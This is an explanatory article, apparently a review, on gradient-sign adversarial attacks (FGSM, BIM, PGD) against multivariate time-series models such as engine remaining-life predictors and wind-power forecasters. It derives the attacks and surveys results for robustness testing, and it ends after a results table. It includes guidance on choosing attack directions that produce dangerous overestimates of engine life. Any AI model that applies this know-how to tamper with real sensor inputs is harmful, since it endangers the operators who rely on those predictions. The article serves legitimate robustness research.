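# Gradient-sign attacks on multivariate time-series models: FGSM, BIM, PGD and PGD with restarts on sensor data

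## Sensor data, prediction models and adversarial perturbations

In machine learning, an adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for a small change to a model's input that makes the output badly wrong. Gradient-sign attacks are among the simplest. They compute how the model's error changes with each number in the input, then move every number slightly up or down, whichever raises the error. Researchers built four of them for image classifiers: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), the projected gradient descent attack (PGD), and PGD with random restarts. These four are now also used to test models that read many sensors over time, such as models that estimate how long an aircraft engine will keep running. Someone able to alter the readings before they reach the model could in principle cause errors on purpose. The attacks are useful even without such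 a person, because they measure how much a model's error can grow when its readings are slightly wrong in an unlucky combination.

Testing a model with random noise does not measure its robustness to adversarial perturbations. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers fail far more often on adversarial inputs than on noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. According to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, this is because zero-mean noise pushes some input values in a harmful direction and others in a helpful one, so its effects mostly cancel. An attack pushes every value in the harmful direction.

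### Readings, windows and models

A multivariate time series consists of readings from several sensors, recorded together at successive time steps. With T steps and N sensors, it forms an array of T rows and N columns, where each row holds all the readings from one time step. A series from a single sensor is univariate.

A model usually takes as input a fixed-length section of a recording, called a window. *RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) uses C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines. Each engine has 21 sensors, but seven give constant readings, which leaves 14 worth using. Two of the models in the study take 80 operating cycles at a time, so one window holds 80 × 14 = 1,120 numbers. From these the model predicts a single number, the engine's remaining useful life (RUL), which is how many cycles are left before it fails. The first engine failed at cycle 192.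 Sliding an 80-cycle window along its record one cycle at a time gives 192 − 80 + 1 = 113 windows, and a single reading can appear in as many as 80 of them.

Models of this kind do one of four jobs.

- In classification, the model assigns a window to a category. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked classifiers of brain signals.
- In forecasting, the model predicts later values of the series. One model in Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, takes 14 hourly records of seven electrical quantities and predicts a household's power use.
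- In regression, the model estimates some other number, such as RUL. Usage is loose here, and many authors count forecasting as regression too.
- In anomaly detection, the model flags windows that depart from normal behaviour. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) deals with the robustness of such detectors.

Most of these prediction models are one of four kinds of neural network. A one-dimensional convolutional network (CNN) slides short filters along the time axis to detect local patterns. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window step by step and keeps a memory that it updates through a set of gates. A gated recurrent unit network (GRU) does the same with a simpler set of gates. A transformer relates parts of the window directly to one another, using weights it computes from the data.

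Gradient-sign attacks apply to all four without redesign because they require only that the output change smoothly enough with the input to have a gradient. Some older methods don't meet this requirement, such as nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping, which compares a series with stored examples after stretching the time axis to align them. This method has no gradient, so an attacker has to use a substitute model.

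### Loss, and the gradient with respect to the input

A loss function turns the gap between a prediction and the true value into a single number. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the true class a low probability. Models that predict numbers usually train on squared error. If an engine has 50 cycles left and the model predicts 57, the squared error is 49.

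Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it maps inputs to outputs, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. For the turbofan window, this gradient is another 80 × 14 array, with one entry per reading. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that reading increases. An entry of 4 means that raising the reading by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04, and a negative entry means that lowering the reading raises the loss.

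One forward pass through the model gives the prediction and the loss, and one backward pass gives all 1,120 entries of the gradient. This pair of passes, called a gradient evaluation, is the natural unit for measuring an attack's computation. FGSM needs one gradient evaluation per window, and the iterative attacks need one per step.

Results for models that predict numbers usually come as the root mean squared error (RMSE):

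RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here n is the number of predictions, ŷᵢ a prediction and yᵢ the true value. RMSE has the same units as the predicted quantity, so the RMSE of 7.62 that Kundu and colleagues report for their GRU before any attack means errors of roughly seven or eight cycles. Large errors weigh more than small ones, so errors of 1 and 9 cycles give an RMSE of 6.4, while two errors of 5 cycles give 5. The error on unperturbed data, called the clean error, is the baseline for every result under attack. RMSE also suits these attacks because, if an attack can perturb each window independently, maximizing each window's squared error maximizes the RMSE of the whole test set.

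### The problem the four attacks try to solve

Write x for the original window, y for the true value, f for the trained model, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation, an array of the same shape as x. The attack problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The max norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. The constraint therefore keeps each reading within epsilon (ε) of its original value. The inputs that satisfy it form the L∞ ball around x, which is a box of width 2ε in each of the 1,120 readings. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe L∞ as the most commonly adopted norm for such attacks.

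An L∞ bound limits how much each sensor reading can change but not how many readings can change at once, so a perturbation with a small epsilon can still be large in the Euclidean norm. For example, changing one reading by 0.3 and changing all 1,120 readings by 0.3 are perturbations of the same size in the L∞ norm, but the second is about 33 times as large in the Euclidean norm.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this maximisation the field's common framework. They described FGSM as a one-step attempt to solve it and PGD as a multi-step attempt. So when two attacks use the same epsilon, model and windows, the one that reaches the higher loss has come closer to the true maximum.

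The true maximum is unknown for a typical network, though, because the loss can rise and fall irregularly across the box and following gradients may lead only to a local peak. Kurakin and colleagues note that none of their own attacks on image models is guaranteed to cause a misclassification. The error that an attack produces is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error within the box. If an attack raises the error only slightly, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

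### The smallest-perturbation problem

Many papers on time series print a different problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

An adversarial perturbation can be defined as the smallest input change that alters the model's output, without a fixed bound epsilon. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced this formulation for images, using a chosen wrong label and the Euclidean norm. Because the exact problem was too hard to solve, the paper used a numerical optimiser (L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, and searched over the weight. Versions of the formula appear in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019), in the forecasting study by Mode and Hoque, and in the work of Kundu and colleagues, which replaces the label with remaining useful life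 (RUL).

None of these papers solves this problem. They instead run attacks that fix epsilon in advance and increase the loss. FGSM moves every reading with a nonzero gradient by the full epsilon, even when a tenth of that would have changed the output. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce minimal perturbations.

For classifiers, the mismatch is mostly a matter of presentation, because the smallest-perturbation problem still makes sense. For regression, the problem has no useful answer unless someone also specifies how wrong the prediction must become. If a model predicts 60 cycles, a change in the readings that shifts the prediction to 60.0001 already satisfies the condition that the outputs differ, and for a model with a nonzero gradient such a change can be arbitrarily small. Su and colleagues address this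 in their formal definition with two thresholds, requiring the error to be at or below the first before the attack and above the second after it.

An error threshold, here 20 cycles, connects the two problems. The smallest perturbation that pushes the error past the threshold has a max norm equal to the smallest epsilon at which the maximum error passes it. An experimenter could estimate this norm from above by running a bounded attack at many values of epsilon. A single run at ε = 0.3 only gives an error reached within that bound.

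### White-box and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the experimenter computes gradients on the model under test. In a transfer attack, the experimenter computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and uses it against the model under test. Transfer attacks work because different models trained on similar data often fail on the same inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted for image classifiers.

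Authors often classify transfer attacks as black-box attacks, but that term covers several situations. *ReLATE+* (2025) uses it for attackers who know nothing about the model's inner workings and rely on its observable outputs. Kundu and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the data but does not know the model, and they test this case with transfer attacks.

Su and colleagues run both tests in one experiment, using four forecasting models with different types of architecture. Each model serves in turn as the surrogate for the other three, so each attack gives four white-box results and twelve transfer results per dataset. A white-box result is better evidence of a model's own worst case, while a transfer result also depends on how similar the two models are.

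### From images to sensor data

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014. They explained that it works because networks behave almost linearly over small distances, so one step along the gradient's sign can change the output substantially. They named LSTMs among the networks designed to behave this way, years before anyone ran the attack on an LSTM engine model. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM, which replaces the single step with many small ones. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard and started it from random points in the ball of allowed perturbations. They also restarted it up to 100,000 times for a single image to see whether different starting points led to very different losses.

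Work on time series began later. In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM on 85 univariate datasets, the first broad transfer of these image attacks to time series. They knew of one earlier attack on time-series classification, against a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. A second line of work, which began with *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019), trains a separate neural network to produce the perturbations. Harford, Karim and Darabi extended that approach to 18 multivariate datasets in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020). Their attack network receives gradient information as an input but does not take sign steps, so their results are weak evidence about the four attacks covered here. Zhang and Wu had already attacked EEG classifiers with a variant of FGSM in 2019. EEG normally comes from many electrodes at once, so Harford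 and colleagues were probably wrong to believe that all earlier attacks had been on univariate series.

The main early work on models that predict numbers from several variables is a pair of 2020 papers by Mode and Hoque, which apply FGSM and BIM to CNN, LSTM and GRU models. One paper covers forecasting of household power and stock prices. The other, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, uses the turbofan data. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues, including Mode and Hoque, added PGD and PGD with restarts and presented them as new for multivariate regression. The application was new, but the restarts date from the 2017 work on images.

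Research on adversarial attacks is still much smaller for time series than for computer vision. *GENADA* (2026) describes time-series classification as comparatively little explored and treats iterative gradient attacks as baselines, and *INTARG* (2026) traces how attacks moved from image classifiers to forecasting. Newer methods mostly add properties that the image attacks lack, such as smooth perturbations or consistency between overlapping windows. Papers still compare these methods with FGSM, BIM and PGD, so a badly configured baseline can make a new attack look stronger than it is.

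## The fast gradient sign method on a sensor window

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the readings, finds the perturbation in the L∞ ball that maximizes that function, and adds it to the real input. It does not search the ball for the true maximum of the loss.

### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the window, and gᵢ its entry for reading i, where i runs over all T × N readings. For a small perturbation δ,

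L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The first term on the right is the loss before the attack, so only the sum depends on δ. The L∞ bound limits each reading separately, |δᵢ| ≤ ε, and moving one reading doesn't use up any of the allowance of another. Each product gᵢδᵢ can therefore take its own maximum. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. The product is ε|gᵢ| either way, which gives

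δ = ε · sign(g)

first-order gain = ε Σ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of g, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the "first-order" gain is the gain that the linear approximation predicts.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the perturbation is bounded in the L∞ norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the first-order gain is ε times the dual of the norm used to bound the perturbation, applied to the gradient. If the bound is on the Euclidean norm instead, the best perturbation is parallel to the gradient. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) shows for time-series classifiers that a sign step is then no longer the best choice.

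### An example with six readings

Take a window with two sensors and three time steps, and let ε = 0.1. Suppose the backward pass returns the gradients below.

| Time step | Gradient, sensor A | Gradient, sensor B | Change to A | Change to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The predicted increase in the loss is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.19. Sensor A's reading changes by the same amount at steps 1 and 2, although the change at step 1 adds 0.08 to the loss and the change at step 2 adds only 0.01.

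Sensor B at step 2 has a gradient of exactly zero, and since sign(0) = 0, FGSM doesn't change that reading. The reading could still be relevant, because its gradient might become nonzero once the other five readings have changed. FGSM computes the gradient only once, before any reading changes, so it can't detect this.

For comparison, suppose each reading moves by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. To first order, the change in the loss then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε times the Euclidean norm of the gradient, which is 0.1 × √1.03, or about 0.10. Random signs match FGSM's gain of 0.19 only when all five readings with nonzero gradients move in the direction that increases the loss, which has a probability of 1 in 32.

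The FGSM perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.224. Under a Euclidean bound of that size, a perturbation of the same length parallel to the gradient would gain 0.227, but it would move sensor A by 0.176 at step 1, well beyond the L∞ limit of 0.1.

### Why large windows are easier to attack

If all n gradients have the same size c, the gain from FGSM is εcn, while the effect of random ±ε noise has a standard deviation of εc√n. The ratio of the two is √n, or about 33 for the turbofan window of 1,120 readings. Gradients of unequal size give a lower ratio. For the same window, it would be about 27 if the gradients followed a normal distribution around zero.

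The gain from FGSM should grow roughly with the square root of the window length. Goodfellow and colleagues found a gain of εmn for a single linear unit with n inputs and an average weight of size m, which suggests that damage grows in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by noting that networks normally start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs. The typical weight shrinks like 1/√n, so the gain grows like n/√n = √n. By the same arithmetic, the effect of random noise stays constant. Going from a 20-cycle to an 80-cycle window would therefore roughly double the gain from FGSM at the same ε, but a test with random noise would show no difference.

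Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for common feedforward networks, including convolutional ones, before they are trained. The growth persisted after training in their image experiments, though stronger regularization (training penalties that keep the gradients small) weakened it. The proof doesn't cover LSTMs or GRUs, so applying the rule to them is a guess.

### How the gradient reaches early readings

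FGSM needs a gradient for even the first reading, although the prediction in a recurrent model such as an LSTM often uses only the last internal state. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* that FGSM works on recurrent networks whenever the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous, as sensor readings are. They used a different method to attack film reviews because words are not continuous.

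The backward pass unrolls the network into one layer per time step and applies the chain rule through all of them. Writing hₜ for the state after step t, the gradient for the readings at step t is

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁) ⋯ (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

In an 80-step window, the gradient for the last step's readings contains none of the middle factors, and the gradient for the first step's readings contains 79. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) showed that such a product shrinks exponentially if every factor has a norm of at most some constant below 1, and that it can explode if the recurrent weights are large enough. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the gradient at the first step is 0.9⁷⁹ ≈ 0.0002 of the gradient at the last.

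LSTM gates reduce this problem in training but don't remove it from the input gradients. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, approximate each factor by the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, one of which is the forget gate, the part of an LSTM that controls how much memory it keeps. They trained LSTMs on artificial windows of 100 steps by 100 features, where a block of shifted values revealed the class. With the block in the middle of the window, the LSTM classified 98.6% of samples correctly, so it must have used those readings, yet a score of how well the gradient sizes matched the signal was 0.000. With the block at the end, the score rose to 0.019. In this case a small gradient meant only that small changes to the readings had little effect, even though the LSTM relied on them.

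The bias towards late readings also depends on training. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated these experiments and found the same bias in a normally trained LSTM, but not in one trained with a modified procedure.

A step proportional to the gradient would barely change the early readings of such a model, while FGSM moves them by the full ε. Under an L∞ bound, moving them doesn't limit how far the other readings can move, but it adds little to the loss. If the gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step back through the 80-cycle window and all sensors are alike, the last 20 cycles supply 88% of the first-order gain, and the ratio of FGSM's gain to that of random noise falls from 33 to about 16. The sign of a tiny gradient is also unreliable, since a slight curvature in the loss can reverse it. FGSM leaves early readings unchanged only if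 their gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

For convolutional networks, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed how much each input affects one output unit. With four layers of filters of length 2, the unit depends on five consecutive inputs, which reach it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. If all weights are equal, the gradients have the same proportions, so the central inputs have the most influence. With more layers, the pattern approaches a bell curve.

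That bias applies to a single output unit. Many time-series networks average their final layer over the whole window, so the gradient enters at every time step with equal weight. Late readings then have no built-in advantage over early ones, and only readings near the two ends have fewer paths to the output. The gradient for a reading can also be exactly zero. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes no gradient back through them. If every path from a reading to the output passes through a unit with negative input, FGSM leaves that reading unchanged.

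### The first broad test on time series

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran their 2019 tests on a residual network (ResNet), a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. They trained it separately on each of the 85 univariate datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification, and attacked the test series with ε = 0.1. On average, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative reductions. Accuracy fell on every dataset except the smallest, where the network was only 30% accurate before the attack.

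The attacks raised the loss measured against the network's own predicted class, not the true test label. This choice is common in image research because a real attacker may not know the correct label. When the network had already misclassified a series, the attack pushed the prediction away from a wrong class, sometimes towards the right one. The results therefore probably understate what the same attacks could have done with the true labels.

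Short series were harder to attack. The dataset with the shortest series in the archive, monthly records of Italian power demand with 24 readings each, was the second hardest for both attacks, and one example series changed class under FGSM only at ε ≥ 0.3. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer points to perturb, which agrees with the √n argument. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the datasets differ in much more than length and three of the six hardest were simulated. Cutting the same recordings into windows of different lengths would be a cleaner test.

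They also applied the perturbed series to a second convolutional network. FGSM reduced its accuracy by 38.2% and BIM by 42.8%, so BIM's advantage over FGSM shrank from about 14 points to about 5. Much of the gain from BIM's extra steps was apparently specific to the network that supplied the gradients.

### What later work changed

Mode and Hoque moved to regression, while other later studies tried different attacks and classifiers. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) retested a ResNet on UCR datasets with five attacks. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, used all 128 datasets of the enlarged archive and a newer convolutional network, InceptionTime, again limiting the perturbation to ±0.1. Accuracy fell from 0.823 to 0.486 under FGSM, 0.453 under BIM and 0.437 under PGD,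 so BIM lowered it by only about 3 points more than FGSM. With ResNet18 on a smaller selection of datasets, accuracies under the three attacks were within one point of each other. The advantage of many steps evidently varies a lot, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show why.

Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, attacked six networks that classify bearing faults from windows of 2,048 vibration readings. FGSM changed the predicted class in 66% to 98% of cases, depending on the network, and PGD in 92% to nearly 100%. PGD may be the better search method, but these results don't establish that, because its perturbations were larger. The study lists a "cost" for each attack, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of signal energy to noise energy, so a lower value means a larger perturbation. For one network it was 1.72 under FGSM and 0.73 under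 PGD, so PGD added roughly ten times as much noise energy. Across the six networks the factor was between about 5 and 13.

Chen and Yan also ran a targeted version of FGSM, which subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong class to make that class more likely. It succeeded in at most about 20% of cases, since reaching one particular class in a single step is much harder than leaving the correct one.

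Other work tries to make perturbations less noticeable. FGSM changes each reading by +ε, −ε or zero, so the perturbation jumps by 2ε wherever the gradient changes sign from one time step to the next. On a smooth signal, these jumps look like jagged noise. *GENADA* reports such artefacts for both one-step and iterative sign attacks, and *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) names detectability as one of the main open problems in attacks on time series.

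### Where one step fails

FordA, a UCR dataset, contains engine-noise recordings of 500 readings each. At ε = 0.1, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that FGSM reduced accuracy by 57.9% and BIM by 70.2%. As they increased ε, BIM drove accuracy almost to zero, but FGSM became less effective. A larger ε-ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so the network's worst-case error can't fall as ε increases. FGSM's decline therefore reflects a limitation of the attack rather than greater robustness in the network.

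The cause is the curvature of the loss. For a single reading, suppose changing it by δ changes the loss by δ − 5δ². The slope at the start is 1, so FGSM raises the reading by ε. At ε = 0.05 the loss rises by 0.0375, and at ε = 0.1 by 0.05, which is the maximum. At ε = 0.2 the loss doesn't change, and at ε = 0.3 the attack lowers it by 0.15. In these last two cases, the step overshoots the best perturbation, δ = 0.1, which is still inside the ball.

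With many readings, the next term of the approximation is

½ε² · sᵀHs, where s = sign(g)

and H is the matrix of second derivatives. This term grows with ε², while the first-order gain grows with ε, so curvature matters more as ε increases. H also has an entry for each pair of readings, since moving one can change the slope for another.

FGSM is exact, meaning it finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, if curvature doesn't change the signs of the gradient within the allowed range. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for logistic regression, where the loss always rises as a weighted sum of the inputs moves in the wrong direction. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of their classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

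Researchers disagree about how closely neural networks resemble this case. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* found that the first-order term dominated in its experiments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces in a network's output along a straight line and found more of them in FGSM directions than in random ones. It concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption. The two findings are compatible, because a curve can have many small bends and still rise overall. Both come from image models, however, and neither shows at what ε FGSM will start to fail on a given sensor model.

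Results on time series suggest that this depends heavily on the architecture. *GENADA* compared FGSM with a ten-step version at ε between 0.3 and 0.4, on three models and three univariate datasets. The ten-step attack changed the predicted class more often in eight of the nine combinations. The gaps were largest for the convolutional network. On one dataset, FGSM changed 6.4% of its predictions and the ten-step attack changed 98.9%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look robust. The one exception was an LSTM trained on power-consumption data, where FGSM changed 36.1% of predictions and the ten-step attack only 11.3%.

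Overshoot is more likely in models trained on FGSM examples, which can learn to resist the full-size step while remaining vulnerable to smaller ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes this failure in image classifiers. Full-size FGSM is close to useless for testing a model trained this way. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that using a slightly smaller step during training, about 7/255 instead of 8/255, gave the same robustness as a more complicated remedy.

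One precaution is to keep the direction of the FGSM step but try several lengths, such as ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and record the highest loss for each window. The shorter steps are still inside the ball, and each needs only one extra forward pass. This catches simple overshoot, as in the one-reading example. It doesn't help when the best direction changes along the way, because then the attack has to compute the gradient again.

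## Loss functions for regression, forecasting and anomaly detection

Computing the gradient again doesn't help if the loss points the attack in a poor direction, or in no direction at all. Both can happen when an attack designed for classifiers is used on a model that predicts numbers. The adaptation itself looks minor. Su and colleagues describe the first forecasting attacks as image attacks with a time series in place of the image and mean squared error in place of cross-entropy. For a forecast of H future values, the loss is

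L = (1/H) Σ (ŷₕ − yₕ)²

where ŷₕ is the forecast for future step h and yₕ is the true value. A model that predicts one number, such as RUL, has H = 1.

Squared error rises when a prediction moves further above or below the true value, whereas cross-entropy rises only when the model gives the true class a lower probability.

### Two maxima

The consequences follow from the linear approximation already used for FGSM. What comes next is a derivation, not an experimental result. Let r = f(x) − y be the clean error of a single prediction, and let g now stand for the gradient of the prediction itself, not of the loss. For a small perturbation,

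L ≈ (r + g·δ)²

The term g·δ is the amount by which the perturbation shifts the prediction. Under an L∞ bound it can take any value from −ε‖g‖₁ to +ε‖g‖₁. The loss is a parabola in this shift, with its lowest point where the shift exactly cancels the clean error, so the highest values lie at the two ends of the range:

- error |r| + ε‖g‖₁, if the prediction moves further to the side where it already errs
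- error ε‖g‖₁ − |r|, if it moves through the true value and out on the other side

The loss has a maximum on the other side of the true value only if ε‖g‖₁ is larger than |r|. If ε‖g‖₁ is smaller, the prediction never reaches the true value and the perturbation only makes the prediction more accurate.

The gradient of the loss at the original window is 2r·g, so the FGSM step is ε·sign(r)·sign(g), which increases the existing error. BIM moves in the same direction because each step leaves the sign of the error unchanged. To reach the other maximum, where the error has the opposite sign, BIM would first have to lower the loss to zero. As long as the linear approximation holds, missing that maximum doesn't weaken the attack, because the absolute error there is smaller by 2|r|.

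### Using the model's own prediction as the label

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the network's own predicted class as the label. For a forecaster, the equivalent is to use the model's prediction on the clean window as the target. The residual r is then zero, so the gradient of the squared error, 2r·g, is also zero, however sensitive the model is. The attack starts at the minimum of the loss, which rises to equally high maxima on both sides. FGSM therefore leaves the window unchanged, and so does BIM, because the gradient is zero at every step. Starting from a random point, as PGD does, avoids the problem.

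Classifiers don't have this difficulty. If a network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy with that class as the label is about 0.105, and it rises as the probability falls.

In real code the failure can go unnoticed. If the label comes from a separate run of the model, rounding may leave r at 0.0000001 instead of zero. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so FGSM still takes a full step of ε, but rounding determines the direction. The attack seems to work because the model's error rises.

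In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this label for untargeted attacks on large pretrained forecasting models. Their PGD attack evidently moved away from the minimum of the loss. On TimesFM, it increased the error by 15 to 49 times the clean error, depending on the dataset. On TimeMoE, it did less damage than a gradient-free search on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input through only some parts of the network, disrupts the gradient. A zero gradient at the start is a less likely explanation, since it would have stopped the attack on TimesFM too.

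In *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023) describe the label for their untargeted attacks as the original output in one place and the true output in another. They probably used the true output, because their untargeted FGSM changed the forecasts considerably.

### When the opposite direction does more harm

Many models have bounded outputs, so pushing a prediction further in the direction of its existing error doesn't always produce the largest error. Suppose an engine has 20 cycles left, the model predicts 18, and its outputs must stay between 0 and 125. The clean error is −2, so FGSM and BIM push the prediction down, where the absolute error can't exceed 20. Pushing it up could produce an error of up to 105.

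The better direction depends on how far the attack can shift the prediction. The table assumes the model is linear until its output reaches a limit.

| Largest possible shift (cycles) | Error after pushing down | Error after pushing up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 22 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 58 |
| 107 | 20 | 105 |

The standard loss sends the attack in the wrong direction when the shift exceeds 22 cycles, and more iterations don't correct this. Once the prediction reaches a hard limit at 0, small changes to the readings no longer affect it, so the gradient becomes zero and BIM stops. Curvature can have a similar effect even without a limit if the prediction responds strongly in one direction and weakly in the other.

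The problem should be worst for engines close to failure, because they have so little remaining life that a prediction has little room to fall below the true value. It also hides overestimates of remaining life, which are more dangerous than underestimates because they may lead an operator to keep a failing engine in service.

A simple remedy is to attack the prediction instead of the loss. One run raises f(x + δ) as far as possible, another lowers it, and the experimenter keeps whichever gives the larger error. FGSM needs only one gradient evaluation and two extra forward passes for this, because the two perturbations are +ε·sign(g) and −ε·sign(g). An iterative attack needs twice as many gradient evaluations, and a fair comparison has to count them. The method also works when r = 0, because the gradient of the prediction doesn't depend on the label.

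### Absolute error and learned directions

As Su and colleagues describe it, the Adversarial Time Series Generator (ATSG) of Wu and colleagues is FGSM with mean absolute error in place of mean squared error. For a model with one output, both losses give the same FGSM step, because the gradient of |r|, sign(r)·g, has the same signs as the gradient of r², 2r·g. At r = 0, common software also returns a gradient of zero for the absolute error, so ATSG would leave the input unchanged there too.

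When a model has several outputs, squared error and absolute error can give gradients with opposite signs for the same input. The gradient of squared error weights each forecast step by its current error, while that of absolute error weights all steps equally and uses only the sign of each error. Suppose a two-step forecast has errors of 5 and −0.5, and raising one reading by 1 would raise the two forecasts by 1 and 4. For squared error, the gradient with respect to that reading is proportional to 5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the attack raises the reading. For absolute error, it is proportional to 1 − 4 = −3, so the attack lowers the reading. Either loss is valid, but an attack that maximises absolute error is at a disadvantage when attacks are compared by RMSE.

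Wu and colleagues built on ATSG with a method that masks each time step in turn to measure its importance, then keeps the perturbation only at the most important steps. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes nVITA, a gradient-free sparse attack that uses an evolutionary search to change a few values per window. It scores untargeted attacks by squared error and targeted ones by absolute error. This kind of search doesn't stall at r = 0, because it compares losses instead of following a gradient.

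The Attack Direction Judgment Method (ADJM) of Jiao and colleagues comes closest to solving the direction problem. It replaces the loss with

L = λ·ŷ, where λ is +1 or −1

and applies FGSM to that. With λ = +1 the attack raises the forecast, and with λ = −1 it lowers it. A support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, predicts λ for each window, and another decides whether to attack the window at all. The gradient of this loss doesn't vanish at r = 0, and the attack can move away from the existing error. The classifier is useful to an attacker who doesn't know the true value. An experimenter who does know it can try both directions and needs no classifier.

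Selecting which windows to attack makes the results harder to interpret. *INTARG* attacks a power-use forecaster only when its prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value, is among the widest of recent time steps. The paper treats wide intervals as a sign of confidence, although they normally indicate uncertainty. It calculates RMSE over the attacked steps alone and reports values up to 2.42 times those of a non-selective attack. If the forecaster is already less accurate at those steps, |r| is larger there and the RMSE would be higher even without a perturbation. Comparing the RMSE with the clean error at the same steps would show how much the attack contributed.

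### Steering a forecast towards a target

A targeted attack replaces the true value in the loss function with a value the attacker wants, and lowers the loss instead of raising it. For forecasts, the target can be any sequence of numbers, so researchers have had to decide which targets are worth testing.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types of attack. An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible. A targeted attack brings it as close as possible to a chosen sequence, such as steadily rising power. A semi-targeted attack makes it as wrong as possible within chosen limits. To enforce those limits, the attack subtracts from the error it maximizes 1,000 times a penalty for leaving them.

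An LSTM predicted eight hours of power output for single wind farms from wind-speed forecasts and past power output, and a CNN predicted eight hours of output for all of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed. PGD ran for 100 steps from the original input and could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. Errors are RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Untargeted PGD |
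|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single wind farms | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| CNN, all Germany | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |

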